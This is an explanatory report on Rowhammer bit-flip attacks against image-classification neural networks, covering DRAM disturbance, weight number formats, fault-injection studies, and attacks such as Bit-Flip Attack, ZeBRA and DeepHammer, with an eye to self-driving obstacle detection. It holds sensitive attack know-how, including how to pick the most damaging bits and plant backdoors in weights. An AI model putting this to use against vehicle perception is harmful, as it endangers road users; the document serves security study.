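# Rowhammer attacks on image-classification neural networks and what they mean for obstacle detection in self-driving cars

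## How Rowhammer changes bits in memory, and where a neural network's weights are kept

Rowhammer is a fault in computer memory that lets an attacker's program change bits (the stored 0s and 1s) it has no permission to touch, by very rapidly accessing a neighbouring part of the memory chip. Security researchers first used it to take over computers, and later to attack neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. A neural network's millions of numbers are stored in memory, and changing just one can make the network useless. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to change a single bit in an image-recognition network on a graphics processor, which reduced its accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing. Self-driving cars use related networks to find vehicles, pedestrians and other obstacles in camera pictures. Whether Rowhammer could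 stop a car from detecting an obstacle depends on how the memory works, which parts of the network are stored there, and what an attacker would have to arrange.

### How a memory chip holds a bit

A computer's main memory consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each bit is stored in its own cell, which has a tiny capacitor that holds electric charge and a transistor that acts as a switch. The bit's value depends on whether the capacitor is charged or empty. The cells form a grid, and the cells along one horizontal wire make up a row.

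To read a single cell, a chip has to open the cell's whole row by raising the voltage on the row's wire. This connects every capacitor in the row to a set of sensing circuits called the row buffer. Engineers call opening a row an activation. Reading drains the capacitors, so the row buffer immediately writes the charge back. Rows that share a row buffer form a bank, and only one row in a bank can be open at a time. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2-gigabyte set of chips with eight banks, each with about 32,000 rows of 65,536 bits.

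The tiny capacitors that store bits in memory leak charge. To avoid losing those bits, the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals by opening it and restoring the charge in its cells. The standard for DDR3, the memory generation of the early 2010s, guarantees that a cell holds its charge for at least 64 milliseconds, and the memory refreshes every row once in that time. Many later chips use a window of 32 milliseconds.

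### Why opening one row disturbs its neighbours

The refresh schedule works only if no cell leaks faster than the standard allows. Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that an ordinary program can make some cells leak faster than that. Each time a row is activated, the voltage on its wire rises and falls, which lets a little extra charge escape from some cells in the adjacent rows. One activation does no harm, but a row can open and close about once every 50 nanoseconds, so more than a million activations can fit between two refreshes, and the small losses add up. If a neighbouring cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, the row buffer reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength, so later refreshes preserve the error.

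Repeatedly opening and closing a row causes the bit flips. When the 2014 team instead held a row open and read from it continuously, no bits flipped. The rapidly activated row keeps its own data because every activation restores its charge.

The same team tested 129 DDR3 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and found bit flips in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The number of vulnerable cells varied from one in one module to ten million in another. In the worst case, about one cell in 1,700 could flip. The team also produced flips on standard Intel and AMD computers using a program with no special privileges.

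This last result turned a reliability problem into a security problem. Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which memory addresses each one may use. A program that exploits Rowhammer accesses only its own addresses, but it flips bits in a physically adjacent row that may not belong to it. The 2014 paper did not include an actual attack, but within a year Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, published two. One broke out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. The other corrupted the tables an operating system uses to control which memory each program can access.

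Some further measurements from 2014 bear directly on attacks against neural networks:

- **Direction.** A disturbed cell loses charge and practically never gains it, so nearly every vulnerable cell flips one way only, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. If the cell already holds the "empty" value, nothing happens.
- **Repeatability.** Over ten rounds of testing on three modules, between 73% and 78% of the vulnerable cells flipped in every round. An attacker who has found such a cell once can therefore expect it to flip again.
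- **Surroundings.** The data in nearby cells matters a great deal, and changing it altered the number of flips more than tenfold.
- **Temperature.** Heating or cooling the modules by 20°C changed the number of flips by less than 15%.

More recent work on DDR4, the generation after DDR3, has found similar results. *HammerSim*, a 2026 paper that presents a software model of Rowhammer, also tested commercial modules and found some regions of a row highly vulnerable while large adjacent regions never failed. The number of distinct vulnerable cells levelled off as testing went on, so each chip has its own largely fixed set of weak cells.

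The physical causes of Rowhammer are less well established than its measured effects. The 2014 paper offered only hypotheses, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) found that existing physical models still did not explain all the major observations on real chips, and proposed revised mechanisms based on detailed simulations. *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) attributes flips in the adjacent row to several electrical effects acting together, some of which fade with distance, while one persists even far from the active row. This gap in theory makes little difference to an attacker, who can find a chip's weak cells by testing it.

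### How many activations it takes

In the most vulnerable DDR3 module of the 2014 study, the first flip appeared after about 139,000 activations of one row. Later memory needs far fewer. Kim, Patel and colleagues tested 1,580 chips for *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) and found minimums of about 10,000 activations in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. In *From Fleet to Lab* (2026), Taneja and Qureshi give a range of 5,000 to 12,000 for DDR5.

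These numbers do not all count the same thing, although researchers often quote them as a single series. The 2014 figure counts activations of one row. The later figures come from tests that activated the rows on both sides of the target, and they give the number of activations per row. The table uses total activations so that the figures can be compared. Its last column multiplies each total by the shortest interval between activations in the relevant tests or memory standard.

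| Memory | Lowest count for a first flip | Total activations | Time needed at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 (2014 tests) | 139,000, one row | 139,000 | about 7.6 ms |
| DDR3, newer chips (2020 tests) | 22,400, each of two rows | 44,800 | about 2.4 ms |
| DDR4 (2020 tests) | 10,000, each of two rows | 20,000 | about 1 ms |
| LPDDR4 (2020 tests) | 4,800, each of two rows | 9,600 | about 0.6 ms |
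| DDR5 (since 2020) | 5,000–12,000, each of two rows | 10,000–24,000 | about 0.5–1.1 ms |

Counted this way, the fall from DDR3 to LPDDR4 is roughly fourteenfold, not the twenty-ninefold given by the raw numbers, and part of it reflects the more effective test method. The trend is still real. Using a single method, the 2020 study found that the minimum dropped from 16,800 to 4,800 between two successive generations of LPDDR4. This is likely because miniaturisation leaves cells holding less charge and sitting closer together.

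The number of row activations needed to flip a bit seems to have stopped falling. The DDR5 range is no lower than the 2020 minimum for LPDDR4, and according to Taneja and Qureshi, the memory industry does not expect the number to drop below a few thousand.

All these figures also come from laboratory tests and describe the weakest cell in the weakest chip. The 2020 team suspended refresh during its tests and disabled every protection it could, so memory in a working computer is harder to attack. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, attribute DDR5's greater resistance in practice to improved target row refresh, a defence inside the chip that refreshes the neighbours of rows accessed unusually often. This defence is incomplete. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, the Phoenix project achieved the first Rowhammer takeover of a standard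 desktop computer with DDR5.

### What a classifier is, and where its weights sit

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class of object it can recognise. The picture is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and contain everything the network has learned.

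Image classifiers are usually judged by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes, so the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 0.1%. ResNet50, the widely used classifier in the opening example, had a top-1 accuracy of 80.26% before Lin and colleagues flipped one bit, and 0.08% afterwards. It still produced scores for every image, but the scores no longer had any useful relation to what the image showed.

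ResNet50 has about 25 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 100 megabytes, more than the small, fast memory inside most processors can hold. So they stay in DRAM while the network runs, and the processor fetches them again for each new picture. They would fill roughly 12,000 rows of the size given above. A graphics card keeps the weights in its own memory, which is also a form of DRAM. Lin and colleagues showed that this memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer on one model of card.

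A flipped bit in a weight lasts because the program normally only reads the weights and doesn't rewrite them. The program uses the altered weight for every later image until somebody reloads the model from disk, where the original copy remains intact. It may not crash or raise an alarm, since it can still multiply by the wrong number.

The better-known way to fool a classifier is to alter the picture. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can lead a network to a wrong answer even when a person would hardly notice them. The main difference is that changed weights can also affect later images, whereas altering a picture leaves the weights intact, so the network classifies the next one as usual. However, an attacker needs access to the computer to alter weights through Rowhammer, but not to alter pictures.

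### What an attacker needs

The first requirement is co-location: the attacker's program must run on the same machine as the network and share memory chips with it. Lin and colleagues point out that the data of both must lie in the same memory bank, because the disturbance only reaches nearby rows. The program needs only ordinary user rights. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim are two customers of a cloud service who take turns on one graphics processor, with error-correcting memory switched off. Cloud customers routinely share machines, but a car has no obvious reason to run a stranger's program next to its vision system, which is why much of the later discussion concerns co-location.

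The attack also requires a vulnerable cell that can flip in the direction the attacker needs. The locations of vulnerable cells differ even between chips of the same model, so the attacker has to examine the memory in the target machine.

Finally, that cell must hold part of one of the network's weights. The operating system decides where a program's data goes, so the attacker must either influence that decision or rely on luck. The odds depend on how many vulnerable cells the memory module has. A 100-megabyte network occupies about one in twenty cells of a 2-gigabyte module. If the module has ten million vulnerable cells, as the worst one in 2014 did, around half a million of them would hold part of the network by chance. If it has only one, the chance that it holds part of the network is about one in twenty, and flipping it may still have little effect, because only a few of the 32 bits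 in a weight greatly affect its value.

### What an attacker may want

How strict these requirements are depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who only wants to destroy the network's accuracy can target almost any weight, as long as the right kind of bit flips, and does not need to know much about the network. Lin and colleagues needed fewer than ten attempts on randomly chosen weights to reduce their classifiers to chance level. But this damage is easy to notice, because anyone who runs a few test images will see that the answers are wrong.

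A more selective attacker may want the network to misclassify one chosen image, such as a particular photograph of a road sign, and classify all others as before. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the network's structure and weights to work out in advance which changes would have this effect. Routine testing would probably miss the change unless the chosen image was in the test set.

The third possibility is a backdoor. The attacker changes the weights so that the network gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a specific visual pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Without the trigger, the network works more or less normally. Unlike an attack on one chosen image, a backdoor can be used repeatedly, on pictures taken after the attack.

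Backdoors require the most precise bit flips, since they usually depend on particular bits in particular weights, and rapid activation may also flip other bits nearby. Fei (2026) argues in *ROBBIN* that earlier attacks of this kind did not account for these unplanned flips, which weakened the backdoor, reduced normal accuracy and made the results vary widely between chips. *ROBBIN* plans the backdoor around the flips that a given chip actually produces. On three DDR4 chips, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for close to 90% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The networks were small and distinguished only ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

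## What a flipped bit does to a classifier: arithmetic and software simulation

Researchers can study how a bit flip affects a classifier without hammering any memory. A test program loads the network, deliberately changes one bit of one weight and measures the accuracy again, a technique called fault injection. The altered network performs the same arithmetic as it would if that bit had flipped in a memory chip, so these tests are strong evidence about the consequences of a flip, though they do not show how easily an attacker could cause one.

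The consequences depend above all on how the computer represents a weight as a string of bits.

### How a computer writes down a weight

Most developers train networks with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The 32-bit format, FP32, has one sign bit (s), eight exponent bits (e) and 23 bits for the fraction (f). Together they stand for the number

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f)

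where e is a whole number from 0 to 255 and f is at least 0 and less than 1. The 16-bit format, FP16, follows the same pattern with five exponent bits, ten fraction bits and 15 in place of 127. The largest number FP32 can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and for FP16 it is about 65,500. Trained weights use very little of this range, since nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1. Both formats reserve an exponent made up entirely of ones for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of a calculation that has no answer, such as infinity minus infinity.

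A quantised model stores each weight as a small integer. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, describe 8-bit integers, which take up a quarter of the space of FP32, as the prevailing choice for running networks on small devices. Each integer ranges from −128 to 127, and the program multiplies it by a step size shared by many weights to recover the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the integer 5 stands for a weight of 0.05.

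### Worked examples

A weight of 0.01 in FP16 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its exponent bits hold 8, or 01000 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the stored exponent from 8 to 24 and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The weight becomes about 655.

The same kind of flip does far more in FP32, where the top exponent bit is worth 128. A weight of 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110. After the flip they hold 254, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, about 2.55 × 10³⁸. A flip in the fraction changes the same weight far less. The second fraction bit is worth a quarter, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the weight to 1.75 × 2⁻¹, or 0.875.

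In a signed 8-bit integer, 5 is 00000101. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −123. If the layer's quantization step is 0.01, the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. The error is large but bounded, because no flip can push a weight in that layer outside −1.28 to 1.27.

The difference therefore comes from the exponent. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), an analysis of bit flips in several number formats, finds that the worst possible error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number. *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) provides a check by comparing FP32 with bfloat16, which is half as long but also has eight exponent bits. As the rate of random bit errors rose, a classifier lost accuracy in exactly the same way in both formats.

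In the FP32 format, the top exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, so practically every weight in a trained network has one bit whose flip would multiply it by 2¹²⁸. The next three exponent bits are 1 for any weight whose size lies between about 0.00003 and 2. Flipping one of them makes the weight much smaller, which has about the same effect as deleting it, and losing a single weight does little harm to a network.

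### How one oversized weight spreads

Suppose the weight that grew to 655 belongs to an early layer, where it multiplies some feature of the picture, such as the strength of an edge, with a value of 0.5. The product is about 328, while all the other products in the same sum might add up to 2. The next layer receives about 330 instead of about 2 and multiplies it by its own weights. If three of those weights are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05, they contribute 6.6, −3.3 and 16.5 to three different sums, and each contribution is again far larger in magnitude than anything else in its sum.

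In a second picture, where the feature has a value of 0.8, the three contributions become 10.5, −5.3 and 26.3. All three are larger in magnitude than before, but their proportions are the same because they depend only on the network's weights. The same thing happens in every later layer. By the last layer, each class's score is roughly a fixed number for that class multiplied by a huge number that varies between pictures but is the same for every class. The class with the highest fixed number therefore gets the highest score for every picture.

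Accuracy falls to the chance level because a network that always gives the same answer is right as often as one that guesses at random. With 1,000 equally common classes, both are right 0.1% of the time, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

Image classifiers spread the error further because they apply the same weight at every position in the picture. In FP32, a weight of 10³⁸ is so close to the format's limit that the next multiplications can exceed it and give infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, and any sum that contains a NaN is itself NaN, so the scores soon carry no information.

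Some oversized weights do no harm. Between layers, most image classifiers apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, so ReLU prevents most of the damage by setting that sum to zero. This suggests that roughly half of all weights, the positive ones, should be dangerous.

### Testing the weights one by one

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 classifiers to count their dangerous weights: eight for handwritten digits, six for CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes), and five well-known networks for ImageNet. The digit networks are small, with about 22,000 to 86,000 weights each. For these, the team's program flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images after each flip.

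Hong and colleagues measured damage as the relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy before the flip. A fall from 80% to 72% is a relative drop of 10%. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative drop of more than 10%.

The team estimated that a full test of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet networks they used a tenth of the test images, flipped only the top exponent bit and drew random samples of 20,000 weights. Because this ignores every other bit, it can only undercount the vulnerable weights. Sampling is still the normal approach, although it has become more efficient. *TreeFI* (2026), which takes the values of the weights into account, needed 79,426 flips to assess one small network, compared with 753,050 for ordinary statistical sampling.

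The results fit the arithmetic closely. In most of the 19 networks, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, including 42% in VGG16, 48% in ResNet50 and 50% in the basic digit network. In ResNet50 and two other ImageNet networks, the share hardly changed when the team raised the threshold from a 10% drop to an 80% drop, so a flip that did noticeable harm in these networks usually caused a drop of at least 80%.

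The team tested the ReLU explanation directly by replacing ReLU in the basic digit network with a variant that lets negative values through. The share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%.

The direction of the flip mattered even more. Hong and colleagues reported it for five networks, and in those networks every harmful flip went from 0 to 1. This included all 1,185,964 harmful flips in their CIFAR-10 version of the AlexNet network. A weak memory cell nearly always flips in only one direction, so this rules out a large share of the cells that an attacker might find.

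Doubling the width of the network's layers left the vulnerable share unchanged, and two common training techniques that keep weights small lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points. Smaller weights help little because even a weight of 0.001 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which gives a number with 36 digits.

The study's most quoted result is that a single bit flip can make a network lose more than 90% of its accuracy. The abstract makes this claim for most of the models, but the main text makes it for all 19. The abstract's version is more plausible because some of the CIFAR-10 networks started at about 84% accuracy, and falling to the chance level of 10% would be a relative drop of only 88%.

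Hong and colleagues also studied a common industry practice, in which a company takes a public network, keeps its early layers and retrains the rest for its own purpose. One of their test cases was a traffic-sign classifier built this way. All the vulnerable weights in the kept layers were still vulnerable in the new network, and so were more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker who has never seen a company's network may therefore be able to identify many of its vulnerable weights from the public one.

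### Choosing the worst bits in a quantised model

An 8-bit model has no exponent to attack, and random flips barely affect it. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) asked whether carefully chosen flips could still destroy its accuracy.

They treated this as an optimisation problem. Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The attack does the opposite and looks for the few bit changes that raise the loss the most. If B stands for the original bits of all the weights and B′ for the altered bits, the aim is to

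maximise loss(B′) − loss(B), where B′ differs from B in at most N bits.

ResNet-18, a mid-sized ImageNet classifier, has 93 million bits in its 8-bit form, and there are more than 10⁹³ ways to pick 13 of them, far too many to try. The search instead uses gradients, which estimate how much the loss would change if a given bit changed. Training software can calculate them for all the weights at once. In each round, the search uses the gradients to find a promising bit in every layer, tries each flip separately and keeps the one that raises the loss the most. It then repeats the process on the network with that bit flipped.

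The attacker must know the network's structure and weights, which makes this a white-box attack. The attacker also needs sample images, 256 in the ImageNet experiments, but not their correct labels, because the undamaged network's outputs serve as the reference.

According to the abstract, 13 flips took ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1%. In the detailed results, 69.8% is the accuracy of the FP32 version, and the 8-bit version that the team attacked started at 69.5%. Each run ended when accuracy fell below 0.2%, and 13 was the median of five runs with different sample images. For ResNet-50, the median was 11 flips out of 204 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

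Rakin and colleagues argue that 13 limited changes can do this because an error introduced early grows as later layers multiply it. When they tested the idea on a CIFAR-10 classifier, twenty flips in the first layer cut accuracy to the chance level of 10%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. They caution that the explanation may be too simple for other designs, and in the ResNet family the chosen bits were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

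The attack never pushed accuracy much below chance. An attacker who alters pictures can fool a network every time by tailoring the change to each picture, but here a single set of damaged weights has to handle all pictures. To get every one wrong, the network would have to retain some information about the right answers. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same group, reports that such attacks send all inputs to one random class. An oversized floating-point weight has the same effect, though no single weight here is extreme.

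### Attacks that need no real images

An attacker who has a network's weights may still lack suitable pictures. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) solves this by generating them from the network itself.

Many classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using the average and spread those values had during training. These stored statistics roughly describe the training images. ZeBRA starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces similar statistics in every such layer and the network assigns it to a chosen class. The resulting images look nothing like photographs to a person, but they are good enough for calculating gradients, which ZeBRA then uses in the same search as the Bit-Flip Attack.

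Park and colleagues ran both methods 50 times on each network. The table shows how many flips it took to bring 8-bit ImageNet classifiers below 0.2% accuracy.

| Network | Bit-Flip Attack, original paper (median of 5 runs) | Bit-Flip Attack, repeated by Park and colleagues (mean of 50 runs) | ZeBRA (mean of 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
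| ResNet-50 | 11 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | not tested | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The middle columns show that a second team reproduced the original attack with similar numbers. The attack was less dependable on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, where about a quarter of the runs had still not succeeded after 50 flips, apparently because the outcome depended on which sample images the search used. None of the ZeBRA runs failed.

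The ZeBRA figures depend on real test images, which an attacker without data would not have. The team used these images to measure a network's accuracy and decide when it was broken. When they used synthetic images for this step as well, the search often stopped too early, leaving ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 12% and ResNet-18 with 8%. Accuracy that low still makes a classifier useless, but it is well above chance.

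MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, sometimes needed only one flip. Park and colleagues trace this to its structure. One type of layer handles each channel separately, so a single bad weight can fill a whole channel with large values. The next layer mixes all the channels, which spreads those values throughout the data. Storing weights as integers thus limits the error in each weight but does not guarantee that the network will stay accurate. Hong and colleagues had found no vulnerable weights in an 8-bit digit classifier, but that network had only about 62,600 weights and an easy task.

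Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reduced the attacker's needs further in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*. They used only the weights to choose which bits to flip, without running the network on any image, real or synthetic. They flipped only sign bits, which changes a weight's sign but not its size. Two such flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy.

This corrects a conclusion of the 2019 study, in which Hong and colleagues reasoned that sign flips could not do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most 2. But they had tested sign flips only on small networks, and in the ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit. They were largely right about random sign flips. When Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in each of 48 ImageNet classifiers, many showed no consistent loss of accuracy. Severe damage comes from flipping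 the signs of a very small number of weights, which an attacker has to identify first.

### Why random errors once seemed harmless

Before 2019, engineers generally thought neural networks tolerated small errors in their weights. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. That result seems hard to explain if half of all weights are vulnerable to a single flip.

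One possible explanation is bad luck in the choice of bits. A random flip in an FP32 weight usually hits one of the 31 bits that matter much less than the top exponent bit. Dividing the share of vulnerable weights by 32 gives the chance that a random flip is harmful, which is 1.3% for VGG16 and 1.5% for ResNet50. The team tested every bit in the eight digit networks, and the chance was between 1.4% and 1.6% for the seven that use ReLU and about 3.1% for the eighth, which lets negative values through. In a network with ReLU, about one random FP32 flip in 70 is therefore harmful, and around 50 random flips would give an attacker even odds of causing serious damage.

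The chance of this kind of harm depends on which way a memory cell can flip. It is practically zero for a cell that can only go from 1 to 0. For a cell that goes from 0 to 1, it is about 3% whenever the cell flips, since around half of the bits in a weight are already 1 and cannot change.

Luck can't explain why none of the 2,600 random flips in the earlier study was harmful. If each flip had a 1.5% chance of being harmful, about 38 should have been, and the chance that none was is less than one in a quadrillion. The networks in the two studies must have differed in some other way.

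The difference is the number format. In the earlier study, *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017), Qin, Sun and Vucinic of the storage company Western Digital rejected floating-point numbers because a single flip could turn a weight of 0.33 into 21,840. Instead, they divided the range between the smallest and largest weights into 65,536 equal steps and stored each weight as a step number. As in an 8-bit model, no error can then take a weight outside the original range.

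The figure of 2,600 parameters also needs correcting. Qin and colleagues flipped every bit at random with a fixed probability and looked for the highest error rate at which a network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy. For their CIFAR-10 network, that rate was 2 flips per 100,000 bits, or between 800 and 900 flips in total. It rose to 1 in 1,000 only after they added a check bit to each weight and set any weight that failed the check to zero. Hong and colleagues' number appears to come from this protected version, as 2,600 is about a thousandth of the network's 2.5 million parameters.

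Even with a bounded format, tolerance for bit errors depended heavily on the task. A network for handwritten digits could withstand errors in 1.2% of its bits, but a larger network that told cats from dogs in ordinary photographs could withstand them in only 0.0001%. The digit classifiers used in much of this research are therefore a poor guide to how well a realistic vision system would tolerate bit errors.

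Direct comparisons confirm that the number format matters. In *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks*, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept working up to an error rate about a thousand times higher with 8-bit integers than with floating-point weights. Breier and colleagues compared formats using physical faults. They loaded the weights of four ImageNet classifiers into a memory chip, 4 megabytes at a time, and struck the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse, which corrupted between 6% and 8% of the bits regardless of format. They then read the weights back and ran the damaged networks on an undamaged computer.

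With FP32 or FP16 weights, accuracy fell almost to the chance level. In one block of FP32 weights, values that had ranged from about −1 to 0.8 now spanned nearly the entire range of the format, and more than 1% of the weights had become NaN. The integer versions generally kept much more of their accuracy. The 8-bit version of the VGG-11 network stayed at around 70%, roughly its normal level. The experiment is evidence about number formats rather than Rowhammer, because the chip was not DRAM and the pulse altered some two million bits at once, many more than an attacker needs.

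The number format explains most of the disagreement between the results, and the position of the bit explains why only about one in 70 FP32 flips does harm. Whether the bits are random or selected matters most in quantised models, where a dozen selected flips destroy the network's accuracy but a hundred random ones have almost no effect.

### What software cannot settle

A test program can flip any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only the weak cells in a memory chip, and most of those flip in only one direction. How much this restricts an attacker again depends on the number format.

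An FP32 version of ResNet50 has about 12 million weights in which flipping the top exponent bit would do serious harm. In the worst memory module of the 2014 tests, about one cell in 1,700 was weak, so about 7,000 of those bits would sit on weak cells by chance. If half of these cells flipped from 0 to 1, the attacker would have thousands of usable targets. A module with only a handful of weak cells would probably have none.

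The Bit-Flip Attack on a quantised model is much harder to carry out because it needs about a dozen particular bits. Even in that worst module, the chance that 13 given bits all lie on weak cells is about 1 in 10⁴². An attacker would have to move the network's data onto suitable cells, or restrict the search to flips that the chip can produce and accept a less efficient set. With a list of a real chip's weak cells, software can estimate how much less efficient that set would be, and Hong and colleagues used recorded flips from 12 memory configurations in this way. Software cannot show whether an attacker on a working computer could get the right part of the network into the right place and keep it there while hammering the neighbouring rows.

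## Attacks carried out on the main memory of ordinary computers

Since 2019, several teams have tested Rowhammer attacks on classifiers using real DDR3 and DDR4 chips. Some mapped a chip's weak cells and then calculated how bit flips in those cells would affect a network. Others did a harder test, hammering a computer's memory while it ran the network.

### Recorded flips and an attacker who knows nothing

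Hong and colleagues also reported that an attacker with no knowledge of a network could use Rowhammer to cut its accuracy by up to 99%. They simulated this attack by running a real classifier and flipping bits in its memory with software, using a database of flips that another team had recorded when hammering 12 memory configurations. They had first built the attack on physical machines, but dropped that approach because results from their own chips would have been hard to generalise. Lin and colleagues also describe the 2019 attacks as simulated.

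The attack targeted the FP32 version of VGG16. The simulated attacker could not choose where bit flips landed, although the team confined them to the memory of the victim's program. The team tested each memory configuration in 25 runs, with up to 300 hammering attempts per run. A run succeeded if the relative accuracy drop exceeded 10%.

On average, 15.6 of every 25 runs succeeded, or about 187 of the 300 in total. Six runs crashed the program, and the remaining hundred or so did no noticeable damage. Crashes were rare because weights filled most of the program's memory, so a stray bit flip was much more likely to hit a weight than an instruction.

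The attack's success depended heavily on the memory chip. The most vulnerable configuration had 21,538 cells that could flip from 0 to 1, the harmful direction for FP32 weights, and the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. The least vulnerable had 1,365 such cells, and the attack succeeded only once, when a single flip caused a relative drop in accuracy of 99.92%. The 99% figure therefore describes the worst damage rather than the usual result of an attempt.

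Hong and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the weights and can control where the victim's data goes. This attacker needs only one suitable weak cell. Finding one took between 4 and 4,679 hammered rows, with a median of 64. The team assumed 200 milliseconds per row, so the search would last between one second and 16 minutes. They also assumed that the attacker can then move the victim's data onto that cell.

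### Why a weak cell is hard to use

Real memory makes it difficult to produce the chain of particular flips that a quantised model usually requires.

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. An attacker may be able to influence which physical page receives a piece of the network, but cannot shift the data within the page. To flip a particular bit, the attacker needs a page with a weak cell in the same position as that bit, and the cell must flip in the direction the attack requires.

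Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, calculated how many memory pages would have a weak cell in a given position. If each cell is weak with probability p and the attacker has tested m pages, the number is about m × p. On the team's server, 37.4 of every million cells were weak, so an attacker who tested one gigabyte (262,144 pages) would find about ten such pages. The weak cells were split almost evenly between those that flip from 0 to 1 and those that flip from 1 to 0, so about five of those pages would flip the bit in the direction the attacker needs.

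With only 0.01 weak cells per million, m × p falls to 0.0026, so the attacker has about one chance in 400 of being able to flip a single chosen bit. If the attack needs r bits in r different pages, and the tested pages are divided equally among them, the probability is roughly

(m × p / r)ʳ

when m × p / r is small. For a chain of 28 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. An attack that works on one module can therefore be hopeless on another, even though the network is the same. The formula also assumes that weak cells are spread evenly, although tests have found them clustered. And since their positions differ from chip to chip, the attacker has to repeat the search on every machine.

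### DeepHammer: a chain of precise flips

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) dealt with the scarcity of weak cells by searching only for bit flips that the memory they were attacking could produce. They used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules. A module had about 600,000 weak cells, or one in every 57,000 cells. Testing one of its 16 banks took about five hours.

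The attacker in this study knew the network's structure and all its weights, had a batch of test images, and could read the file containing the weights. The search for bits to flip used gradients, like the earlier Bit-Flip Attack, but considered only bits that the attacker could match to a suitable memory page, with at most one flip per page. The table gives some results for 8-bit image classifiers.

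| Network | Test images | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 3 | 90.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 90.7% | 10.9% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 2 | 72.0% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 24 | 69.5% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23 | 75.6% | 0.17% |

The team tested 12 pairings of a network with a dataset, which the abstract describes as 12 architectures and four datasets. Two of the pairings recognise spoken words rather than images. The attack reduced the accuracy of all 12 to about chance level or below with between 2 and 24 bit flips.

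These are the accuracies if every chosen bit flips. Yao and colleagues describe the hammering itself in most detail for VGG-16, which they attacked with three chains of 13, 18 and 20 bits. Each attack took between 66 and 96 seconds and left accuracy just under 11%. The hammering stage took less than ten minutes for every network.

Flipping extra bits along with the chosen ones weakened the attack, and more than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells. The team therefore had to develop a form of hammering that flipped one cell without flipping the others.

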